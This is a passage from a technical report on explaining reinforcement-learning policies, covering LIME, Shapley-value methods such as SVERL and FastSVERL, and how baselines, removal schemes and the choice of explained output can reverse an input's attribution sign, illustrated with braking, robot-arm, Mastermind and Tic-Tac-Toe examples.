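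Using the average state as the baseline shows what is unusual about the present state, but the average may be a state that cannot occur. For example, a car that spends half its time in each of two lanes has an average position on the line between them. Expected gradients avoids this problem by computing integrated gradients from many states that did occur and averaging the results. In the 4x − x² example, weighting baselines of 0 and 2 equally gives (3 − 1)/2 = +1. Outside reinforcement learning, *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that, when classifying particle-physics events, a zero baseline gave poor attributions and an average of background events gave consistently more reasonable ones.

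### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the policy's outputs. Lu and colleagues applied it to their radar policy as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 artificial states by adding random noise to the current one. The noise for each input matches how much that input varied while the policy was running.
2. Run the policy on every artificial state.
3. Give each artificial state a weight of √exp(−D²/a²), where D is its distance from the current state and a is the *kernel width*, here 2.5.
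4. Fit a linear model that minimises the weighted squared error, plus a small penalty on large coefficients.
5. Read the coefficients as the explanation.

The radar policy outputs a tracking time for each target. If a policy instead chooses from a list of actions, LIME can treat the choice as classification and return a separate set of signs for each action, as in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025). *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) mentions that LIME has also been used to explain how an autonomous vessel docks.

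In this version, a coefficient is a slope averaged over a neighbourhood, so a positive sign means that the score tends to rise with the input around the current state. LIME's default software for tabular data instead cuts each input's range into four bins and replaces the input with a 1 if an artificial state falls in the same bin as the current state and a 0 if it doesn't (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). A positive sign then means that being in this bin, compared with the others, raises the score. Suppose a braking score falls as the gap widens, and the current gap is in the lowest bin. LIME on the raw input gives the gap a negative coefficient, and the default version gives it a positive one.

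### How the sampling width can change a sign

Suppose a car's probability of braking rises gently with closing speed until the speed reaches 3, where the policy switches to swerving:

| Closing speed | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

The current speed is 2. A line fitted to the speeds 1.5, 2 and 2.5 has a slope of +0.1, so closing speed supports braking. A line fitted to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal weights has a slope of −0.13, so closing speed opposes braking. The narrow fit describes how the policy brakes, while the wide fit mixes this with the switch to swerving. The wide fit also predicts a braking probability of only 0.3 at the current speed, half the true value. Comparing the fitted and actual outputs at the current state would reveal this error. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision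 Trees* (2026) describes this kind of failure when it warns that linear models may miss curved decision boundaries.

Sampling too narrowly can make every coefficient zero. This happens when the explained output is 1 if the policy picks the action and 0 otherwise, and every nearby sample leads to the same action. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel (2022) also got all-zero coefficients for a wine classifier at a kernel width of 0.1, and found that changing the width could drastically change the explanation. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg prove that an input's coefficient can cancel out at particular intermediate widths, and warn that LIME can then drop an input that matters to the prediction.

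A width also means little without the scale of the inputs. Lu and colleagues divide positions in metres by 10 million, so a target at the edge of the radar's 20-kilometre range has coordinates no larger than 0.002. Unless the software rescales the inputs before measuring distances, a width of 2.5 barely distinguishes near positions from far ones.

Random sampling is another source of variation. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) reports that small changes in the sampled data can produce very different linear functions for the same policy. Rerunning LIME with several random seeds and widths shows which signs are stable, and takes little compute for a small policy.

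Like masking, LIME can create states that never occur. In the radar data, a target's distance and its tracking cost rise together, but LIME varies them separately. Lu and colleagues developed DL-LIME, which varies the other 11 inputs and uses a second neural network to predict the five matching tracking costs. The average error in imitating the policy's tracking times fell from 2.27 to 1.95, but computing time per decision rose from 0.42 to 1.70 seconds. If those errors are in seconds, like the tracking times, they are still very large, because no tracking time can exceed 2.5 seconds.

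Lu and colleagues also let the fitted linear models control the radar. DL-LIME's models scored 44,900 on radar performance, compared with 40,100 for ordinary LIME's and 43,900 for the policy. DL-LIME's score is weak evidence of a good explanation, because a model that outperforms the policy cannot be copying all of its decisions.

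## Shapley values for a policy

Unlike occlusion and integrated gradients, the Shapley value averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. This defines how to divide credit among the inputs, but not how the policy would act while some of them are still unknown. Different assumptions about that behavior can change a contribution's sign.

### The formula and its axioms

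Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 for games in which players form groups and share a payoff. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members, where parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together. If the parties join a vote one at a time, the second to join turns a failing vote into a passing one. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has far fewer seats.

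For a policy, the players are the n inputs, and the payoff v(C) is the explained output when only the inputs in the set C are known. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [c! (n − c − 1)! / n!] × [v(C and i) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out input i, and c is the number of inputs in C. The term v(C and i) − v(C) is the change in the output when input i becomes known. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

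Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: as before, the contributions sum to the output minus its baseline value, here v with no inputs known.
- *Linearity*: if one output is a weighted sum of two others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Symmetry*: two inputs get equal contributions if they make the same difference to every set of the remaining inputs.
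- *Nullity*: an input gets zero if it makes no difference to any set.

Nullity is a separate requirement from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Giving every input an equal share of the total satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it violates nullity because inputs that have no effect also receive a share.

All four axioms concern v. They guarantee a unique division once someone has chosen v, but they don't help with choosing it.

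### SVERL's policy game

A network trained on complete states has no defined behaviour when some of its inputs are missing. Beechey and colleagues object to training a new policy for each set of inputs, because such a policy solves a different problem and so may not resemble the original. Replacing the missing inputs with a special value meaning "unknown" would also leave the original network's behaviour undefined, because the network was not trained with that value.

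Their own answer is part of SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, first set it out, and their 2025 paper develops it into a game played by the inputs:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | known inputs) × π(s′, a).

Here π(s′, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s′. The sum runs over the states that match the current one on every input in C, and p weights each state by how often it occurs when the policy runs. So v(C) is the average probability of action a over the matching states that the policy visits. When no inputs are known (C is empty), v(C) is the average over all visited states, and this is the baseline.

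Suppose a car has two inputs, the gap to the vehicle ahead and whether that vehicle's brake lights are on:

| Gap | Brake lights ahead | Share of visited states | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | On | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Short | Off | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Long | On | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Long | Off | 0.4 | 0 |

The gap is now short and the brake lights ahead are on, so the car brakes with a probability of 0.9. The average braking probability over all visited states is 0.4, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features. The average is 0.7 among states with a short gap and 0.8 among states with brake lights on. If the gap is revealed first, it raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.7. If it is revealed second, it raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9. The gap's contribution is the average of these two increases, 0.3 and 0.1, which is +0.2. The same calculation gives the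 brake lights +0.3.

In a state with a short gap and no brake lights, the car brakes with a probability of 0.4, the same as the baseline. The short gap contributes +0.28 and the absence of brake lights contributes −0.28, so a probability at the baseline can result from two strong influences that cancel.

Beechey and colleagues justify this choice of v by proving that it is the closest policy to the original, in expected squared error, among all policies that use only the known inputs. This holds because the average is the best single guess under squared error. When the gap is short, the real probability is 0.9 in 60% of the visited states and 0.4 in the rest. A policy given only the gap must output one probability for both cases. An output of 0.7, the average, gives an average squared error of 0.06, while 0.65, the midpoint, gives 0.0625. Any drop from the full policy to this approximation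 then measures how much the missing inputs were needed. The argument depends on the error measure. Under absolute error, the best output would be 0.9, the more common of the two values.

Because p comes from running the policy, the contributions depend on where the policy runs as well as on the network. If the same car moved to a city where it braked 60% of the time, the total to divide would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 in the first state and from 0 to −0.2 in the state without brake lights.

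The game uses action probabilities because averaging the actions themselves can give a meaningless result. Suppose a program codes left as 1, straight on as 2 and right as 3, and the policy turns left in half the matching states and right in the other half. The average action is 2, straight on, which the policy never chooses in those states. Beechey and colleagues point out that earlier studies had this problem when they applied SHAP to policies that output a discrete action.

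Continuous actions such as torques can be averaged, so for policies that draw actions from a bell curve of fixed width, SVERL sets v(C) to the mean action averaged over the matching visited states. This average is again the closest approximation, in squared error, that uses only the known inputs. Beechey and colleagues give no worked example for continuous actions, because one would require estimating how often each state occurs in a continuous space.

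### How correlation reverses a sign

SVERL uses *conditional removal*, which fills in unknown inputs with values that occur together with the known ones. The alternative is *marginal removal*, which keeps the known inputs and copies the unknown ones from a randomly chosen visited state, whether or not the combination makes sense. The two methods agree if the inputs are independent, but can give the same input opposite signs if the inputs are correlated.

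Take the linear braking policy from earlier,

braking score = 2 × closing speed − gap,

with both inputs standardised as before. Suppose that their correlation is r and that the expected value of either input is r times the other. A positive r is plausible for a car that approaches slower traffic from a distance, since the closing speed is high while the gap is wide and has dropped by the time the gap is short. In the current state both inputs are 1, so the score is 1, compared with an average of 0.

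Under marginal removal, knowing one input doesn't change the value filled in for the other. Closing speed alone gives a score of 2, and the gap alone gives −1. Their contributions are +2 and −1 at any r. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that in any linear model, marginal removal gives the same contributions as a baseline at the averages.

Under conditional removal, a closing speed of 1 implies an expected gap of r, so

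v(closing speed) = 2 − r,

and a gap of 1 implies an expected closing speed of r, so

v(gap) = 2r − 1.

Averaging over the two orders gives

closing speed: ½ × [(2 − r) + (1 − (2r − 1))] = 2 − 1.5r

gap: ½ × [(2r − 1) + (1 − (2 − r))] = 1.5r − 1.

| Correlation r | Closing speed, conditional | Gap, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| 2/3 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.65 | +0.35 |

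The gap switches from opposing to supporting braking at r = 2/3. At r = 0.9, learning the gap first raises the expected score from 0 to 0.8, because a wide gap tends to come with a high closing speed. Learning it after the closing speed lowers the score from 1.1 to 1. The average of these two changes is positive only because the gap carries information about the closing speed, since the policy itself subtracts the gap.

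### The case for each kind of removal

Conditional and marginal removal have long shared one name. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values, Lundberg and Lee's 2017 SHAP paper defined the value conditionally but suggested computing it with marginal removal. The 2023 SVERL paper adds that earlier reinforcement-learning studies applied the SHAP package directly, implicitly treating the inputs as independent.

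The main argument for marginal removal is that it gives zero to any input the policy ignores, while conditional removal can give such an input a share. For example, if a score equals x₁, and x₂ is correlated with x₁, then x₂ gets a share because it helps predict x₁. This doesn't violate nullity, since x₂ affects v. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that dropping an input should mean averaging over its values without conditioning on the other inputs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, reaches the same conclusion and calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective.

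Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using a health survey of 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index, but when they added it to the list of inputs to explain, conditional removal gave it a contribution and reduced the contributions of the others. An engineer can therefore get a different explanation of the same controller by adding an unused sensor to the list.

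The main argument for conditional removal is that marginal removal, like masking, can run the policy on states that never occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits, where keeping some pixels of one digit and filling in the rest from others produces images that aren't digits. The paper proposes ways to compute the value from realistic inputs only. Someone can also manipulate a model's output on unrealistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes how researchers altered models that relied solely on a sensitive attribute, such as racial background, changing their output only outside the range of real data. Marginal Shapley values then gave that attribute no credit, although it still determined every decision on real data.

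Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional removal because they think a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. They also think that giving ignored inputs a contribution of zero is less useful than it sounds, since a neural network usually makes some use of every input. The second argument is only partly convincing, because an auditor who wants to know whether a controller relies on a faulty sensor would still benefit from a method that gives a barely used sensor a contribution close to zero.

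To illustrate the disagreement with an extreme case, suppose two sensors always give the same reading, which is now 1 and averages 0. Three policies that use the scores 2x₁ − x₂, x₁ and x₂ act identically in every state that occurs.

| Score | Marginal contributions of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional contributions of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ | +2 and −1 | +0.5 and +0.5 |
| x₁ | +1 and 0 | +0.5 and +0.5 |
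| x₂ | 0 and +1 | +0.5 and +0.5 |

Conditional removal treats the three policies as the same, since they behave identically while both sensors work. Marginal removal distinguishes them, which would matter if one sensor failed. However, the signs from marginal removal describe behaviour outside the states the policy has visited, where a neural network may behave erratically.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and offer an experiment for each side. For marginal removal, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by contribution, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model an input's marginal contribution is exactly the change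 from setting that input to its average.

To test conditional removal, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of the genes. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional contributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones. The aim there was to learn about biology through the model. With a controller, the aim is usually to explain the model itself, and they recommend marginal removal for most work of that kind. Conditional removal is suited to finding which readings would let an observer predict the controller's action.

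### Causal removal and the robot arm

Correlation alone doesn't show whether changing one input would change another. *Causal removal* uses knowledge of which inputs influence which. It sets the known inputs to their current values, lets the inputs they influence respond, and leaves the inputs that influence the known ones at their usual values.

In the braking example at r = 0.9, suppose first that the whole correlation arises because closing speed influences the gap. Setting closing speed to 1 then moves the expected gap to 0.9, but setting the gap to 1 leaves the expected closing speed at 0. If the influence runs the other way, so do the calculations:

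| Removal at r = 0.9 | Closing speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +2 | −1 |
| Causal, closing speed influences gap | +1.55 | −0.55 |
| Causal, gap influences closing speed | +1.10 | −0.10 |
| Conditional | +0.65 | +0.35 |

All four rows sum to 1. If neither input influenced the other and both depended on something else, such as traffic density, causal removal would give the same numbers as marginal removal. Confusingly, Chen and colleagues call marginal removal "interventional", meaning an intervention on the numbers fed to the model. Causal removal simulates an intervention in the world, which would also change other readings.

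*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares causal and marginal removal on a real robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. The policy has eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs move the shoulder, elbow and wrist and open or close the gripper. Remman and colleagues trained the policy in two simulators, then recorded 15 episodes on the real arm. They explained the policy's actions at three moments, when the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever. They filled in unknown inputs using the episodes without those moments.

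The causal version requires specifying which inputs influence which. The order here was the target angle, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the distances, and finally the lever's current angle. The joint angles determine where the gripper is, so they influence the distances, which help determine how the lever moves.

Causal removal generally gave larger contributions to the joint angles, and marginal removal to the distances. During the pull, the two distances made up more than half of the total size of the marginal contributions for three of the four outputs. Both sets of inputs contain much the same information about the arm's position, so the methods differed mainly in which set they credited. Their results were broadly similar for the gripper during the push, when all but one input had a negative contribution. Negative values for this output mean "close", so these inputs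 supported keeping the gripper closed.

Remman and colleagues argue that the causal results fit human intuition better, since a controller has to know where the joints are to move them. The evidence is thin, because it covers only three moments from one policy and includes no independent measure of which explanation was right. One result also went against their intuition that the lever's position should matter for grasping it. When the arm grasped the lever, causal removal gave the lever's current angle the smallest contributions overall. They suggest that the method had passed some of the angle's credit to inputs earlier in the order.

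Their software also required some false assumptions. The target angle is random and influences no other input, but it still had to be placed in the causal order. The joint angles had to influence the gripper opening, which they don't necessarily do. These assumptions seem to have done little harm to the target angle's contributions, which were about the same under both methods. But in general, a wrong causal order changes the contributions. In the table above, reversing the arrow changes the gap from −0.55 to −0.10.

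### Estimating the value by sampling

A policy with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets of inputs, and SVERL averages over visited states for each one, so exact computation quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Beechey and colleagues computed exact values for a Minesweeper board with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states, which they describe as the limit of what is feasible.

*Permutation sampling* replaces the full average with a random sample of orders. With marginal removal, one round for input i works as follows:

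1. Put the inputs in a random order and draw a random visited state.
2. Take input i and the inputs before it from the current state, and the others from the drawn state. Run the policy.
3. Replace input i with the drawn state's value as well, and run the policy again.
4. Record the first output minus the second.

The average over many rounds approaches the Shapley value. For conditional removal, the drawn states must match the current state on the known inputs. Matching states are easy to find in a small board game, but two readings from a continuous sensor are almost never identical, so continuous inputs require a model of which values occur together. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* offers either a generative model that produces realistic values for the missing inputs or a network that learns v directly.

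The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Estimates of small contributions can therefore easily have the wrong sign. Suppose the estimate for an input is +0.04 with a standard error of 0.03. The 95% interval is 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.03, or about −0.02 to +0.10, which includes zero. If the true contribution is +0.04, about one run in eleven will produce a negative estimate. A bar chart without intervals would show this input as supporting the action in most runs and opposing it in others. Slightly more than twice as many rounds would narrow the interval enough to exclude zero, if the estimate stayed at +0.04.

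Correlation between inputs makes conditional Shapley values harder to estimate. In simulations with a three-input linear model, Chen and colleagues found that the estimates converged more slowly as the correlation increased. Strong correlation also makes a value's sign depend on the kind of removal, so the signs that require the most careful interpretation also take the most samples to estimate.

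*Kernel SHAP*, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, estimates all the contributions together. Like LIME, it fits a linear model, but each input in that model is a 1 if it is known and a 0 if it isn't. It chooses the contributions φ that minimise

Σ k(C) × [v(C) − v(no inputs) − sum of φ over the inputs in C]²,

on condition that the contributions satisfy efficiency. The weight of a set with c inputs is

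k(C) = (n − 1) / [(number of sets of size c) × c × (n − c)].

With four inputs, sets of one or three inputs have a weight of 0.25, and sets of two have 0.125. Small and large sets get the most weight because they show an input's effect when few or nearly all of the other inputs are present. With exactly these weights, the solution is the Shapley value. In practice the program evaluates only a sample of the sets, so the answer is an estimate and needs intervals too.

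In the braking example at r = 0.9, conditional removal gives a score of 1.1 for closing speed alone and 0.8 for the gap alone. These sum to 1.9, but the contributions must sum to 1. The best fit subtracts half of the 0.9 excess from each, which leaves +0.65 and +0.35, as before. Standard Kernel SHAP uses marginal removal, so it would start from 2 and −1, which already sum to 1.

### FastSVERL

Sampling must be repeated for every state and whenever the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train neural networks to predict the contributions. Their method, FastSVERL, uses two networks to explain a policy's actions.

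The *characteristic model* learns v. During training, it receives a visited state in which a random set of inputs has been overwritten with a value that never occurs, and it tries to predict the probability that the policy gives an action in the full state. Its loss is the average of

[π(s, a) − prediction from the inputs in C]²

over visited states, actions and sets. Unlike the original policy, this network learns during training what the special value means. It can't know the hidden inputs, so its best prediction is the average over the states that match, which is exactly SVERL's v(C). In the earlier table, a model that sees only a short gap should learn to predict 0.7. Even a perfect model would keep a squared error of 0.06 there, so the loss doesn't go to zero.

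The *Shapley model* takes a complete state and an action and outputs one contribution per input. Its loss is the weighted squared error of Kernel SHAP, averaged over visited states and actions. The characteristic model supplies v. After training, the Shapley model can explain a new state in a single pass.

Nothing in this loss forces the contributions to add up to the right total. FastSVERL therefore adds a correction:

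corrected φᵢ = predicted φᵢ + (residual / n),

where the residual is the full output minus the baseline, minus the sum of the predicted contributions. Every input gets the same share. If the Shapley model minimises its loss exactly, this correction produces the exact Shapley values, because Kernel SHAP's weights treat all inputs alike and the condition on the total shifts every contribution by the same amount.

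Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on versions of Mastermind. The smallest has 8 inputs and 53 states, so they could compute exact values for comparison. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both the characteristic model and the models that explain the expected return. Shapley models trained on an approximate v were less accurate than those trained on the exact v, so errors carried over from one network to the next. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, so this bound can't establish the sign of a contribution smaller than 0.1.

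In larger versions of the game, training took roughly the same number of updates as the number of states grew several thousandfold:

| Inputs | States (at least) | Updates for the characteristic model | Updates for the Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

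In a separate test on grids of different sizes and dimensions, the number of updates grew roughly polynomially with the number of states, while the number of inputs made little difference.

Exact values are infeasible to compute for the three large games, so these figures show only that training stabilizes, not that the contributions are correct. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that a Shapley model can learn to explain the characteristic model's mistakes. In one position they show from the largest game, guesses 2 to 4 are enough to deduce which letters the code contains. These guesses had the most positive contributions to the agent's next guess, while the now redundant first guess contributed almost nothing. A sensible player would rely on the same guesses, so the explanation is plausible, though this doesn't confirm it.

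A simpler variant drops the characteristic model. Each time the loss needs v(C), it draws one visited state that matches the known inputs and uses the policy's probability there. Single draws are noisy, but their average is correct, and minimising squared error recovers that average. In the smallest game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training with exact values. The variant needs matching states, which are again difficult to find with continuous sensors.

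FastSVERL can also learn while the policy is still changing. When Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks only once or twice per policy update, the error jumped as the agent's play improved quickly. With 10 or 50 updates per policy update, the error stayed relatively low. If new experience isn't available, the networks can learn from the agent's old training data, with each example weighted by how likely the current policy is to take the recorded action compared with the old policy. This weighting reduced the error, but not to the level reached with fresh data. The weights are based only on action probabilities, whereas v depends on how often the current policy visits each state.

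The correction for efficiency can itself reverse a sign. Suppose the Shapley model predicts four contributions that sum to 0.38, while the action's probability is 0.50 above the baseline. The residual is 0.12, so each input gets an extra 0.03:

| Input | Predicted contribution | Corrected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | +0.30 | +0.33 |
| Lane signal | +0.15 | +0.18 |
| Gap | −0.02 | +0.01 |
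| Road temperature | −0.05 | −0.02 |

The gap now appears to support braking, although the network predicted that the gap opposed it. An input with a predicted contribution of zero would have ended up at +0.03, so the correction can restore efficiency but violate nullity. The corrected numbers add up exactly, so checking the sum can't reveal the problem, but checking the size of the residual can. Here, any corrected contribution between 0 and +0.03 had a predicted value of zero or less, so its sign comes from the correction. Retraining the networks from different random starting weights provides a further check, because a sign that changes between runs is too uncertain to report.

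## How the choice of output changes the sign

Even an exact Shapley value gives an input's sign only for the output being explained. An input can support an action when that output is a logit and oppose it when the output is a probability, even if the policy, state, baseline and method are the same.

### The logit, the margin and the probability

Suppose a policy chooses between braking and coasting, and both logits are 0 at the baseline. Input A adds 1 to the braking logit and 2 to the coasting logit. Input B adds 3 to the braking logit. The *margin* is the braking logit minus the coasting logit.

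| Inputs present | Braking logit | Coasting logit | Margin | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| B | 3 | 0 | +3 | 0.95 |
| A and B | 4 | 2 | +2 | 0.88 |

In the current state both inputs are present, and the policy brakes. A contributes +1 to the braking logit but −1 to the margin, because it raises the coasting logit more. Its Shapley value for the braking probability is about −0.15, the average of the drop from 0.50 to 0.27 when A is added first and the drop from 0.95 to 0.88 when it is added second. So A supports braking when the output is the logit, but opposes it when the output is the margin or the probability.

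The logit differs from the other outputs because the softmax function depends only on differences between logits. A second network could be identical to the first except that it subtracts 2 from both logits whenever A is present. It would brake with the same probability as the first network in every state, yet A would contribute −1 to its braking logit. Training that depends only on the action probabilities can't distinguish these two networks, so the sign of a contribution to a single logit may be an accident of training.

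The probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so each input's contributions to them sum to 0, and an input that supports one action must oppose at least one other. For example, input A contributes +1 to the logit for braking and +2 to the logit for coasting, so it appears to support both. Its contributions to the probabilities are −0.15 for braking and +0.15 for coasting, so by this measure it opposes braking and supports coasting.

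Probabilities compress effects near 0 and 1. A always lowers the margin by 1, but this lowers the probability of braking by 0.23 when A is alone and by only 0.07 when B has already made braking likely. When a policy is very confident, an important input can therefore get a tiny contribution. The margin avoids this compression but requires naming a rival action, and with three or more actions an input can raise the margin over one rival while lowering it over another.

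### Disagreement between the margin and the probability

A and B each have the same sign whether the output is the margin or the probability. This is guaranteed if the baseline is one fixed state and the inputs' effects on the margin are additive, because an input that raises the margin then also raises the probability, whatever the order of the inputs. It is not guaranteed when the baseline is an average over many states.

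*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* explains why the sign can change with the choice of output in logistic regression, where the log-odds correspond to the margin between two actions. Suppose a braking policy has an average margin of 1 and two independent, normally distributed inputs, closing speed and gap. Their effects on the margin have standard deviations of 2 and 1, respectively. In the current state, the gap is average and closing speed is slightly below average, which lowers the margin by 0.2. By the paper's formula, closing speed contributes −0.2 to the margin but about +0.03 to the probability of braking.

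The positive number comes from reduced uncertainty. Learning that closing speed is near its average rules out very high and very low values. Above a margin of zero, the probability curve flattens as it approaches 1, so a large fall in the margin lowers the probability more than an equal rise increases it. Ruling out both extremes therefore raises the expected probability, and here that increase is larger than the small decrease caused by the lower margin.

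The paper also simulated a million cases for each of several settings and counted how often the signs disagreed. It included a third output, the decision itself, which is 1 if the margin is at least zero and 0 otherwise. With an average margin of zero, the results were:

| Typical effects of the two inputs on the margin | Margin against probability | Probability against decision | Margin against decision |
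|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 21.63% | 21.63% |
| 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 17.51% | 21.63% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 0.30% | 21.63% |

When the effects are small, the probability curve is almost straight over the range that occurs, so the probability behaves like the margin. The probability behaves more like the decision when the effects are large, because nearly every value is close to 0 or 1. Raising the average margin to 1 in the middle row increased the disagreement between margin and probability to 10.71%. These percentages come from a model with two independent inputs and can't be carried over to a neural network, but the disagreement occurs even in this policy, which is about the simplest possible.

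The paper recommends explaining whichever output is in use, which is the decision for a bank that accepts or rejects loans and the probability for a bank that estimates its default rate. By the same reasoning, the output to explain is the probability if a policy samples its actions and the decision if it always takes its top-scoring action.

The decision is hard to explain, however. With two inputs, each contribution jumps by 0.5 as the margin crosses zero, so two almost identical states can get very different explanations. The decision's gradient is also zero everywhere except at the jump, which rules out gradient methods. The margin is a practical substitute, although in these simulations the signs of its contributions differed from those for the decision in more than a fifth of cases.

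### A "bad" object can be the reason for a move

Q-values add a complication of their own, because they measure how well the agent expects to do as well as which action is better. Suppose that Ms. Pacman can go left or right, and that a ghost is on the right:

| Explained output | Without the ghost | With the ghost | Ghost's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(left) | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Q(right) | 6 | 1 | −5 |
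| Margin of left over right | −1 | +3 | +4 |

Ms. Pacman goes left because of a ghost, and without it she would have gone right. An object saliency map for that move still gives the ghost −1 and so labels it "bad".

The −1 combines two effects. The ghost lowers the value of the best available move from 6 to 4, a change of −2. It also turns left from a move 1 point worse than the best into the best move, a change of +1. Only the second effect influences the choice. The same thing happens whenever a danger makes every option worse but some much worse than others, which is common for a controller that has to avoid accidents.

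An input can contribute negatively to the chosen action's Q-value even when it has no influence on the choice. Beechey and colleagues show this with a small grid in which the best move is north from every square. The return is 8 from the two squares in the lower row and 9 from the two in the upper row, so the average is 8.5. For an agent in the lower row, knowing the row lowers the expected Q-value of going north from 8.5 to 8, whether or not the column is already known. The row therefore contributes −0.5, but it doesn't oppose going north, since the agent would go north from either row.

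Subtracting a rival action's Q-value from the chosen action's removes whatever the two actions have in common. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on counterfactual Shapley values, uses this difference as the output to explain.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

SVERL, the Shapley framework from the previous section, makes the choice of output explicit by defining a separate game for each of three targets. The *behaviour* game divides an action's probability, as described there. The other two concern the return.

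In the *outcome* game, v(C) is the return the agent would actually get if it observed only the inputs in C whenever it was in the current state, and all inputs in every other state. When inputs are missing, it chooses actions using the average action probabilities from the behaviour game. An input matters only if losing it would change what the agent does and that change would affect the return.

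In the *prediction* game, the agent's behaviour stays the same and only an observer's information changes:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | known inputs) × estimated return from s′.

The road-sign example from the start of the report distinguishes all three. Either the direction or the distance alone identifies the junction, so the two inputs always get equal contributions.

At the second junction, where the sign points left, a vehicle that can't see it turns left half the time, which is its average behaviour over the two junctions. Turning left reaches the goal for a return of 9, and turning right leaves the map for a return of −1, so its expected return is 4. Seeing either input raises this to 9. The contribution of the direction is therefore

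½ × [(9 − 4) + (9 − 9)] = +2.5.

An observer's prediction rises from 8.5 without the sign to 9 with it, whereas at the first junction the sign lowered it. The table sets these results beside the earlier ones for the first junction:

| Explained output | Contribution of direction, first junction | Contribution of direction, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
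| Outcome: return the vehicle gets | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction: estimate of the return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

These numbers also depend on how the vehicle would act if it could see only the direction or only the distance on a sign. Beechey and colleagues consider a vehicle that ignores distances and turns at random if it can't see the direction. The direction then gets +0.5 for the turn at the first junction and +5 for the return at the second, and the distance gets 0 for both.

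In their Mastermind game, the relation between the three targets changes as the agent learns more. The agent has three guesses and loses a point for each wrong one. The hidden code is AB, and it guesses AA, BA and then AB:

| Guess | Main inputs | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | The empty row where the guess will go | Positive | Zero | Negative |
| BA | The clue that one letter is in the right place | Positive | Positive | Negative |
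| AB | The previous guess and its clues | Positive | Positive | Positive |

The empty row identifies the start of the game, when the agent always guesses AA. It doesn't affect the outcome, because every opening guess is equally good, but it lowers the predicted return, because the agent has no clues yet. By the last guess, the clues leave only one possible code, so they determine the guess, secure the return and indicate that it will be high.

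The contrast between outcome and prediction is clearest in Tic-Tac-Toe. Beechey and colleagues had an agent play perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ended in a draw and the expected return was always zero. In one position, the opponent had two marks in a line and the agent had to block the third square. The opponent's two marks contributed most to the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. All nine squares contributed exactly zero to the prediction, because seeing a square doesn't help to predict a return that is always zero.

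Several earlier studies applied the SHAP package to an agent's value function, which amounts to the prediction game with marginal removal. In this position, that analysis would suggest that no square mattered.

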